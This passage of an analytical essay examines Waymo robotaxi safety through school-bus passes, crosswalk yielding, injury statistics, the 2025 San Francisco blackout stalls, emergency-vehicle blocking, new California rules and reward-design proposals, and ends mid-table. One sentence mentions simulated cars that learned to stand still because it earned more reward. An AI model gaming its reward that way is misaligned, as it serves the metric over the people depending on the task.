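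By mid-January, most of Austin's passes still dated from before the update. If NHTSA counted all of those, it must have found roughly 20 after the update, in Austin or elsewhere. The fact that most passes came after the update doesn't by itself show that it had no effect, because the later period was longer and Waymo was expanding. Suppose there were 20 passes in the 13 school weeks before the update and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, with twice as many Waymo cars on the road. Then 60% of the passes would have come after the update, but the weekly rate per car would have fallen by about two-thirds.

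Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the pass and act on it.

Waymo's main defence is that none of the Austin passes caused a collision and that its cars do better than human drivers. It points out that human drivers in the district used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. Over a ten-month school year, that is about 5,000 in five months, roughly 200 times the number the district attributed to Waymo in a similar period. By that comparison, Waymo's cars did better if they made up more than about 1 in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The district has since reduced violations by human drivers, so that share would now have to be larger. Nobody can check Waymo's claim without knowing its actual share.

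Even a favourable comparison with human drivers would not reflect that a flaw in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it. A careless human driver passes one bus, and a fine may change what she does next time. Once Waymo finds a flaw, it can correct every car at once, so it is reasonable to expect an update to do more than lower the rate of illegal passes.

### People waiting at a marked crosswalk

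At a crosswalk, a self-driving car's software has to judge whether a person wants to cross. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, described trying to cross the street near his home in San Francisco. He would step onto the painted stripes, look at an approaching Waymo car and wait to see whether it stopped. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes him as saying that the cars often didn't, even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across. In one week, he filmed Waymo cars failing to yield more than a dozen times.

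Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, also treats the videos as evidence of a pattern. The videos show that the problem occurred repeatedly, and because the crosswalk was marked, there is little doubt about who should have gone first. But to show how often Waymo's cars yield, Fowler would have to report how many stopped for him as well as the more than a dozen failures. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the same figures for people driving on that street. The single crosswalk may also be a hard case because the road has a 35 mph speed limit.

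In 2024, NBC Bay Area surveyed 30 crossing guards at more than 20 San Francisco schools. Nearly a quarter of them, about seven people, said that a Waymo car had almost hit them in the past year while they were guiding families across the street. Crossing guards watch traffic as part of their job, and a guard standing in a crosswalk gives about as clear a signal to stop as a pedestrian can. But the survey relied on memory, and each guard had to decide what counted as almost being hit.

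For a broader investigation published in June 2026, CNN reporters reviewed police reports, calls for service, city council meetings and other public records, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars had put people in potentially dangerous situations. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes the findings about people outside the cars. San Francisco residents reported close calls between Waymo cars and pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. A cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered when she collided with Waymo cars blocking a bike lane.

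The records include only complaints that someone filed, so they could understate the problem. But people may be quicker to report a robotaxi than an ordinary driver who does the same thing. CNN's figure also covers much more than failures to yield, including cars on the wrong side of the road and on light-rail tracks. Waymo told CNN that it completes more than half a million rides a week, so hundreds of incidents would be a tiny share of them even if many more went unreported.

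CNN also examined crash reports. According to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary of the investigation, Waymo wasn't at fault in most of the roughly 1,200 crashes it had reported since January 2025, and none of the crashes in which it seemed to be at fault caused an injury classed as serious. The investigation therefore supports both the complaints about how Waymo's cars drive and the company's claim to a good injury record.

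The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive that year so that they would cope better with busy city traffic. A more assertive car spends less time blocking the drivers behind it, but it may also leave more pedestrians waiting at crosswalks.

### The crossing game

Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed this conflict in 2018 as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. He predicted that automated cars would be so cautious that pedestrians could step out in front of them with impunity. This would benefit pedestrians but slow the cars in busy districts and make them less attractive to use.

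The table shows the game with invented numbers. Each figure is the time a player loses in seconds, with a collision counted as 1,000,000 for both:

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Pedestrian 0, car 6 | Pedestrian 1,000,000, car 1,000,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 3, car 6 | Pedestrian 10, car 0 |

If cars always yield, pedestrians do best by stepping out every time. If 300 people an hour then cross one at a time and each stops traffic for 6 seconds, cars stand still for half of every hour.

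Now suppose that the car sometimes drives on, with probability q, and the pedestrian can't tell when it will. Stepping out loses her 1,000,000q seconds on average, and waiting loses 10q + 3(1 − q). Stepping out is better only if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q<3+7q$$

or when q is below about 3 in a million. Even a 1 in 300,000 chance that the car won't stop is enough to keep a well-informed pedestrian on the kerb, and traffic flows again.

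The threat deters pedestrians only because a car could kill them, and it protects people unequally. An adult who understands the risk waits and loses a few seconds. People who don't understand the threat or can't see the car coming, such as small children and blind people, are the most likely to step out anyway. If 1,000 people a day stepped out regardless, cars that failed to stop for 1 in 1,000 would hit one person a day on average.

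A robotaxi can drive past anyone who hesitates and brake for anyone in its way, so it doesn't have to carry out the threat. This bluff works on people who don't know the car is bluffing. In the game, a pedestrian who commits first gets to cross, because the car then does better by yielding. If she pauses to check that the car is stopping, she loses her turn. Fowler's videos fit this pattern, since he stepped onto the crosswalk, waited, and watched the cars go by, but they don't show what the software was calculating.

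The San Francisco evidence also counts against one part of Millard-Ball's prediction. He expected pedestrians to gain an advantage because self-driving cars would always yield, but in 2024 Waymo's cars clearly didn't always yield. Videos of those failures can't show whether people would exploit a car that did. A fair test would record how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crosswalk, then repeat the count after residents had got used to the robotaxis.

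Cities can also use signals to keep traffic moving. In the example with 300 people an hour, a signal that let everyone cross together for 15 seconds each minute would stop the cars for a quarter of the hour instead of half. Pedestrians would have to wait, but they'd know when they could cross, and nobody would have to threaten them.

### How often Waymo's cars injure pedestrians

The best evidence in Waymo's favour is its injury record. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the cities where it operates, based on 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is a smaller independent comparison. It is a preprint and hasn't yet completed peer review.

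| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Crashes counted | any reported injury | serious enough to report to police |
| **Pedestrian crashes** | 7 | 1 |
| Expected at human rates | 93 | about 4 |
| Difference | −93% | −76% |
| 95% interval | −97% to −84% | −97% to +69% |
| **Cyclist crashes** | 9 | 3 |
| Expected at human rates | 65 | about 2.5 |
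| Difference | −86% | +19% |
| 95% interval | −94% to −74% | −62% to +269% |

The intervals in Waymo's column are rough calculations from its crash counts, and they treat the human figures as exact. Waymo reports both reductions as statistically significant.

Waymo counts its own crashes, including minor ones, from reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the figure for human drivers because, by a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data.

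The adjustment for unreported crashes is open to question because it relies on a national estimate that may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's 7 is still 89% lower. The human figure would have to be more than six times too high before chance could plausibly explain the gap. The comparison probably contains some error, but an error that large is hard to believe.

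Teoh and colleagues avoided the adjustment by reading the crash narratives and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's overall rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, with an interval of 60% to 75%, which is strong independent support. The pedestrian estimate is based on a single crash, so the data fit anything from a huge improvement to a rate well above the human one. The data show no advantage for Waymo in crashes with cyclists. The study covers 2021 to 2024, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since then.

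The researchers also warn that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This makes Waymo's overall injury rate look better, but it has much less effect on the rate for pedestrians, who are at risk whether or not anyone is in the car.

Another criticism is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, so a car can beat that average without being as good as a careful driver. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this point in its title. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so a crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate.

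Robotaxis could injure fewer people per mile than human drivers and still cause more injuries in total if they add enough traffic. David Zipper, a journalist who covers transport for Bloomberg, raises this concern in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026). By Waymo's figures, its cars injured as many pedestrians in 271 million miles as human drivers would in about 20 million, so they would have reduced pedestrian injuries as long as at least 8% of their miles replaced human driving. The concern about added traffic is stronger for congestion, because an extra trip takes up road space however safely the car drives.

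Streetsblog NYC also points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco didn't fall after Waymo arrived, going from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. This is weak evidence about the cars themselves, because human drivers still do most of the driving in the city.

Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. In August 2026, a Waymo car was involved in a Dallas crash that killed a pedestrian. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in that crash or in two earlier fatal ones.

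### Fewer injuries with poor yielding

An injury rate and a yielding rate measure different things, so one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose that human drivers and robotaxis each meet a million people who are waiting at crosswalks, and that every car that fails to stop makes someone wait another 10 seconds:

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cars that fail to yield | 500,000 | 600,000 |
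| People injured | 10 | 1 |
| Extra waiting | 1,389 hours | 1,667 hours |

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, robotaxis could injure 90% fewer people than human drivers do while failing to yield 20% more often, because their sensors don't get distracted and they brake quickly when someone steps out. Waymo's cars may actually yield more often than people do. Injury data can't show whether they do, because most failures to yield injure nobody.

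Pedestrians are responsible for part of such a safety record. A person who jumps back from a car that isn't stopping prevents a collision, which improves the car's record. Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If a pedestrian fell while getting out of the way, or stepped back into the path of a cyclist, the incident wouldn't count. The figures for human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison of crash rates is fair, but it omits some of the harm that poor yielding can do.

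Yielding in the wrong place can cause injuries too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car in Palo Alto that stopped inside a crosswalk during a right turn to yield to a cyclist approaching from the sidewalk. The car blocked the cyclist's path, and the cyclist rode into its side and went to hospital.

Measuring this behavior requires records of encounters that didn't end in a collision. Austin had them because its school buses carry cameras. Most crosswalks have no such cameras, and CNN notes that federal and state rules don't require Waymo to keep a full record of near misses. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed. California has taken the more modest step of letting police cite the operators of driverless cars, so a company there can face a penalty for breaking a traffic law even when nobody gets hurt.

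## Robotaxis that stop in the road

Most of the failures at crosswalks and school buses involved a car that kept going when it should have stopped. Stopping can also cause harm, because a stopped car takes up road that other people need. When a car's software can't determine what to do, stopping for a few seconds rarely hurts anyone, so designers use a stop as the fallback for many kinds of problem. But the harm grows with the length of the stop and the number of other cars stopped at the same time, and the software in a single car may not have either piece of information when it decides to stop.

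### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then go in order of arrival, but a car sometimes first sends a request to remote assistance to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

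They also worked at the start of this blackout. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that more cars sent requests as the blackout continued into the evening, and that answers took longer than usual, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cars waited at intersections with their hazard lights on.

At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused service at 6 p.m. The company told the hearing that it hadn't paused earlier because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. This protocol was reasonable for each passenger, but it kept cars in the dark streets for longer.

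The main figures come from Waymo, city officials and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026):

| December 20 blackout | |
|---|---:|
| Waymo cars that entered the outage zone, noon to 11 p.m. | just over 800 |
| Dark signals they crossed | more than 7,000 |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 |
| Cars that someone had to retrieve | about 63 |
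| Calls from city dispatchers to Waymo's hotline | 31 |
| Longest time on hold | 53 minutes |

About 800 cars were in the zone, so the 1,593 long stops averaged about two per car. Some accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count may also include stops by cars that were only stuck in the gridlock, which Waymo attributes mainly to the outage.

The length of the stops matters more than their number, but Waymo hasn't published it. At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, the company declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January Waymo had also withheld the number of stalled cars. The company claimed this number was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for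 refusing to answer.

At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### When every car asks at once

A check that is harmless when rare can fail in a large outage. In an invented example, ten remote assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. A car in the blacked-out area reaches a dark signal every 3 minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five of them, or once every 15 minutes of driving.

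If the outage is small and only 30 cars are in the area, they send 2 requests a minute. Each car waits 30 seconds, and hardly anyone notices.

If 600 cars are in the area, they start by sending 40 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer only half of them. The queue grows, but not forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars that are still moving send exactly 20 requests a minute. With N cars in the area and W of them waiting,

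$$\frac{N-W}{15}=20,\quad\text{so}\quad W=N-300$$

The wait is then W ÷ 20 minutes:

| Cars in the area | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting | Wait for each answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 150 | 10 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 600 | 40 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 900 | 60 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Once there are more than 300 cars, each extra car adds one to the queue, and the number moving stays at 300. A test with 150 cars would not reveal this, because the wait is the same as with 30.

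In the example, doubling the number of assistants or halving the number of requests would be just enough for the team to keep up with 600 cars. Waymo says it did some of both. It sent its cars an update with information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for large incidents, but did not say by how much.

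If cars request fewer checks, some wrong decisions go uncorrected. A signal can look dark because of glare or a broken lamp while drivers on the other road still have a green light, and a car that treats the intersection as a four-way stop could pull out in front of them. But if the car has data showing that the whole district has lost power, a signal that looks dark almost certainly is, so the check is much less useful. Giving cars that data is therefore a better fix than making them less cautious in general.

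Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how long the car waits for an answer. Suppose each check prevents, on average, harm equal to 10 minutes of delay, and a waiting car holds up four others. A 30-second wait delays the five cars by 2.5 minutes in total, so the check is worth making. A 15-minute wait delays them by 75 minutes, so the check does more harm than good. A rule for when to ask that ignores the wait will get one of these cases wrong.

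The published staffing figures don't fully explain the overload. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in the six hours from noon until Waymo paused service, or about 19 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed an answer, 70 people could have spent about three and a half minutes on each and still kept up. So either the requests came in bursts, as Waymo's account suggests, or answers took unusually long, or far fewer than 70 people were free to help San Francisco.

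The breakdown was mostly an "operational management failure", as Philip Koopman called it in Fortune (2025), because the cars would have moved on if the answers had come quickly. But their designers also made them stay where they were while they waited, apparently with no time limit short enough to help. These cars were following a fallback rule, unlike the simulated cars that learned to stand still because it earned them more reward. The designers could have chosen a different rule, such as pulling over before the intersection.

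### Hundreds of cars with the same weakness

Human drivers make mistakes too, but they seldom all make the same one at once. Suppose that each of 800 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour, independently of the others. On average, 0.8 cars stall per hour, and more than five stall in the same hour only about once every seven months. If instead all 800 share a weakness that stalls the whole fleet in 1 hour out of 1,000, the average is still 0.8 per hour. The average is the same for both fleets, even though a city can easily work around five stalled cars and 800 could close much of its centre.

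Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis stalled in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as a separate case, because a car correctly told to proceed still cannot move if the one in front is waiting for its own answer.

In a larger disaster, more cars would probably need help, and help would be harder to give. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that after Waymo's response to the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But an earthquake might also cut the connection between the cars and remote staff.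 Adding staff would not help then, and a car that needs an answer before it can leave an intersection would be stuck there.

### The ambulance in Austin

Even one car can cause trouble if it stops in the wrong place. On March 1, 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a video captured a Waymo car blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo said the car was making a U-turn, and the chief of the city's emergency medical service said the incident did not affect patient outcomes.

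A car that pauses partway through a U-turn sits across the road, so a stop that would be harmless at the kerb can block several lanes. Pausing for an approaching emergency vehicle is correct in most positions, but here the Waymo car needed to finish the turn or back up. The public evidence doesn't show whether it failed to recognize the ambulance, couldn't find a path it classified as safe, or was waiting for help.

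The chief's statement is good evidence that this delay caused no medical harm, but it is weak evidence about the next one, because the effect of a lost minute depends on who is waiting for the ambulance and whether another crew is closer. If 1 in 50 blocked ambulances made a patient's condition worse, a city would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no harm in 20 such incidents.

### San Francisco's records before the blackout

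San Francisco had been collecting reports of stopped robotaxis for years. In January 2023, its transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The authority's letter, which the Assembly's paper summarizes, drew on 911 calls about driverless cars obstructing traffic or driving erratically. The unplanned stops appeared to last from minutes to hours.

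These records count calls and other reports from the public, not stops. The authority thought they captured only a fraction of the total, because most of the reported stops happened late at night with few people around, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car. But several people may call about the same car. The records also don't include miles driven, so they can't show whether the cars were getting better or worse.

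The authority found that reported failures were concentrated downtown, at intersections, on transit and bike routes, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal injury crashes occur. The cars may have had the most trouble on complicated streets, but busy streets also have more witnesses and perhaps more robotaxis, either of which could produce the same pattern.

The commission approved the expansion in August 2023. San Francisco applied for a rehearing, objecting in part that Waymo would not have to report any data on its "street interference incidents". Cruise had also won permission to expand, and within days of the approval its cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. At the time, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

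### New rules for emergencies

NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers on July 8, 2026, describing a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", the term that Cruise's chief executive had reportedly used for the San Francisco dragging. He called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", which in safety engineering means that the system isn't good enough for its task even when nothing in it has broken.

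Morrison's examples include cars that blocked ambulances and cars that drove into active emergency scenes. If the software stopped cars more readily when it detected flashing lights, fewer would enter emergency scenes, but more would block fire engines. The software has to work out where the crew needs to go and move the car out of the way, which may mean driving on, reversing or crossing a line it normally wouldn't cross.

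NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Morrison noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or even jailed, but Axios reported in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for doing the same.

California has more specific rules. The DMV adopted them on April 28, 2026, and the provisions on emergency response took effect on July 1, as Digital Policy Alert records. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the Assembly's paper, they include these requirements:

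- A company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, with staff who can see the car's situation.
- First responders beside a car must be able to reach such staff just as quickly through a two-way voice link.
- Local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, and no more cars may enter.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or keep its cars off the road in certain weather, without suspending its permit.

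The 30-second rule would have spared the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars, so it wouldn't have stopped the queue from forming. The two-minute limit covers only how quickly the company sends its order to the cars. Cars stuck in gridlock can't leave even if the order arrives promptly, so clearing an area works best if officials act before traffic stops.

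Three days after these provisions took effect, Waymo cars caught in holiday gridlock on July 4 ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Answering calls promptly doesn't clear the road when a car's battery is flat. To prevent this, the company must recall its cars while they still have enough charge to get through a jam, and allow for all of them running low at about the same time.

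Lurie then wrote to the state asking for tighter rules, and a city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, sent a letter of inquiry about the July 4 breakdown, according to KQED. On September 4, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) circulated a proposed decision on robotaxi service. It would have no legal effect unless the commissioners approved it, which they could do on October 8 at the earliest.

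The DMV took its toughest measure since then on November 11, when it barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A week later, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). In May, it had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Waymo's update for power outages could not have been expected to help with any of these problems, since they involved other hazards.

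### Measuring a blocked road

At the March hearing, Waymo opened its defence by saying that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. Even if that figure is right, it has no bearing on the ambulance that waited 40 minutes, because a crash rate leaves out delays to other people unless they involve a crash.

There seems to be no agreed measure of how much a robotaxi obstructs others. Counting stops is the easiest, but it treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. If a cars arrive each minute behind a car that blocks the only lane for T minutes, then aT cars get stuck, and they wait for half that time on average. Their total delay is about

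$$\tfrac12\,a\,T^2$$

before counting the time the queue takes to clear. With 10 cars arriving a minute, a 2-minute stop causes 20 minutes of delay in total, while a 20-minute stop causes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. The second stop is 10 times as long but does 100 times as much harm. Some drivers will turn round or find another route, which reduces the total, but the longest stops will usually still account for most of it. Those are the figures that Waymo withheld.

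California's new rules replace reports on disengagements with reports on *vehicle immobilization*, among other things. A car counts as immobilized if it stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The company must report how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, whether it stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were immobilized at the same time. The last item is especially useful because it would reveal fleet-wide failures that an average hides.

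The definition leaves out a car that drives itself away, however long it stood in the lane. Under the rules, a remote assistant who answers a question isn't driving the car, so a 20-minute wait for a confirmation wouldn't count. Taken literally, the definition would have covered about 63 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout, or 4%. The Assembly's paper gives the blackout as an example of immobilization, so lawmakers may have a broader meaning in mind. If the DMV applies the narrow definition, a company could lower its count of immobilizations by leaving a car to wait for remote assistance when a driver could have moved it sooner.

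California police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice has no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper, whereas a human driver would have to pay a fine.

### What human drivers block

The companies can fairly reply that human drivers block roads too. People double-park, break down, and enter intersections they can't clear. In the blackout, police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and there would have been gridlock even with no robotaxis on the road. Crashes also close lanes, often for much longer than two minutes, so a fleet that crashes less saves other drivers some delay, and a full account would have to include that.

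A stopped car is usually easier to move if it has a driver. A firefighter can knock on the window and point, and the driver can mount the kerb or reverse into a driveway. With a driverless car, the crew has to contact the company first. San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that its crews can't always get through, and that even when they do, remote staff sometimes can't move the car. The emergency crews then have to move it themselves.

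To settle the question, researchers would need comparable figures for both kinds of car on the same streets and at the same hours:

- minutes spent blocking a lane per thousand miles driven, including stops that end without outside help
- the number of people held up
- the share of encounters with emergency vehicles in which the car delays the crew, and for how long
- the largest number of cars stopped at once

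Robotaxi companies already have most of this data in their logs. Comparable data on human drivers is harder to get because nobody logs an ordinary driver's stops, but traffic cameras could provide a sample, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did for illegal passing. Taxis and delivery vans would make a better comparison than private cars, since they also stop often to pick up or drop off. Fire and ambulance services could start by noting every vehicle that delays their own journeys, whether or not it has a driver, and for how many minutes.

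## Three proposals for weighing everyone on the road

Better records would show how much harm robotaxis do when they block a lane or pass someone at a crosswalk, but designers would still have to decide how much each kind of harm should count. Researchers have proposed putting a monetary value on every outcome, ranking driving rules by importance, and sharing risk fairly among road users.

The invented crossing from earlier can test the three proposals. Driving past the woman, who has the right of way, carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting her, and stopping delays the car and each of the eight behind it by 6 seconds. Driving past the man waiting for a friend carries the same risk, but he doesn't want to cross. Under a good objective, the car would always stop for the woman but not for every bystander.

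### A price for every outcome

Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a drive by how much it changes the expected net profit of everyone it affects. This puts every outcome in dollars, so the designer can add them up without inventing weights.

Governments already put a price on the risk of death. The *value of a statistical life* is the total a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the value is $14.2 million. That is the current US figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). The department also uses a value of travel time when it evaluates new rules, according to its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*.

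Knox and colleagues cite the 2020 value, $11.6 million. Suppose that 1% of collisions at the crossing would kill the woman and that everyone's time is worth $20 an hour. Then:

- risk of driving on: 1/100,000 × 1/100 × $11,600,000 = $1.16
- delay to each waiting car: 6/3,600 × $20 = 3.3 cents

The car yields as long as the total delay costs less than the risk. At 35 cars, the woman loses her priority. Other years' values move that point:

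| Base year | Value of a statistical life | Price of the risk | Cars at which she loses priority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 | $9.1 million | $0.91 | 28 |
| 2020 | $11.6 million | $1.16 | 35 |
| 2025 | $14.2 million | $1.42 | 43 |

The department raised its figure because prices and incomes rose, not because anyone decided that cars should wait longer for pedestrians. If the price of time had risen by the same proportion since 2020, to about $24.50 an hour, the pedestrian would still lose priority at 35 cars.

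Relative to delay, these prices penalize crashes much more heavily than the published reward functions do. With the 2025 value, hitting a pedestrian costs $142,000 on average, the same as 7,100 hours of delay (about 26 million seconds). The 2018 intersection reward treated a crash as no worse than 200 seconds of delay. Its crashes were between cars, which are less deadly than hitting a pedestrian, but even if they were a thousand times less deadly, the official prices would equate a crash with more than 100 times as much delay as that reward did.

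With nine cars waiting, the delay costs 30 cents, so the car stops for the woman. It also stops for the man, because the risk of hitting him has the same dollar value. If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right, stopping for him is worthwhile, although better prediction could make it unnecessary. But when 43 cars are waiting, the car drives past both of them, because the calculation leaves out the woman's right to cross. The car is therefore least likely to stop for her on the busiest roads, where she most needs that right.

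Adding the pedestrian's own time hardly helps her, because waiting 10 more seconds costs 5.6 cents, less than the delay to two cars. Adding injuries helps more. If nonfatal collisions did $200,000 of harm on average, the risk would cost $3.40, and she would keep priority until about 100 cars were waiting.

The designer could also put a price on breaking the law. If one in every 1,000 failures to yield led to a $200 fine, the expected fine would be 20 cents per failure, which offsets the delay to six cars. Knox and colleagues found this kind of pricing difficult. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and it also costs the police and courts money. A designer who includes all of this may count a collision twice. A price based on enforcement also gives the woman's right of way less weight wherever the police are less likely to see a violation.

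Progress is also hard to value. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Both cover the same share of the route on average, but the researchers would much rather use the second taxi. To value the difference, the software would have to account for why someone is travelling, since missing a trip to a pharmacy matters more if the passenger urgently needs medicine than if she wants a snack.

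A public agency sets the main prices, and anyone can look them up, unlike any robotaxi company's weights. The agency's single figure for a life also avoids valuing people by what they can afford, as a survey of each neighbourhood's willingness to pay might do. But the agency developed these values to assess regulations and public projects, such as those covered by its benefit-cost guidance for grant applicants, USDOT (2024). A new road layout spreads small risks over many people, whereas the car at the crossing imposes its risk on one woman to save time for others.

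Measuring the objective in money would help traffic flow, because it would count the delay to every driver. But the car would have to estimate the length of a queue that its sensors can't fully detect. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained on such an objective.

### Rules in order of importance

A designer can rank the woman's right above delay so that it doesn't depend on the length of the queue. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was done at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by Aptiv.

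A *rule* in their system is a function r that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. The rule should still guide the car when the car has to break it. A rule against speeding can count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that must speed does so briefly. A rule against harming people can measure the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. The rule that Uber's car followed in Tempe gave it no reason to brake in that situation.

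A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities among them. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule r′ that x violates less:

$$r(x)>r(y)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{there is } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

No amount of compliance with lower rules can make up for a worse violation of a higher one. But the designer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths, from A, the shortest, to D, the longest:

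| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind it | yes | no | yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes |
| C: move out around it | no | yes | no |
| D: move out on a longer path | no | yes | no |

Suppose getting past ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest, with lane-keeping and clearance in between but not ranked against each other. A is the worst path, and C is better than D because it is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank B against C. The car takes C if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, and B if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues found this difference when they planned paths around a stopped vehicle with each order.

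If the obstacle were a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, this choice would determine how much room she got. A weighted reward can also favour C, but its designer has to find weights that work in every combination of circumstances. If safety ranked above lane-keeping, time spent across the centre line could never outweigh hitting a pedestrian, whereas under the CIRL reward it could.

### When the top rule stops the car for good

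At the crossing, the obvious rulebook puts collision risk first, then yielding to anyone with the right of way, then delay:

| | Collision risk | Fails to yield | Total delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
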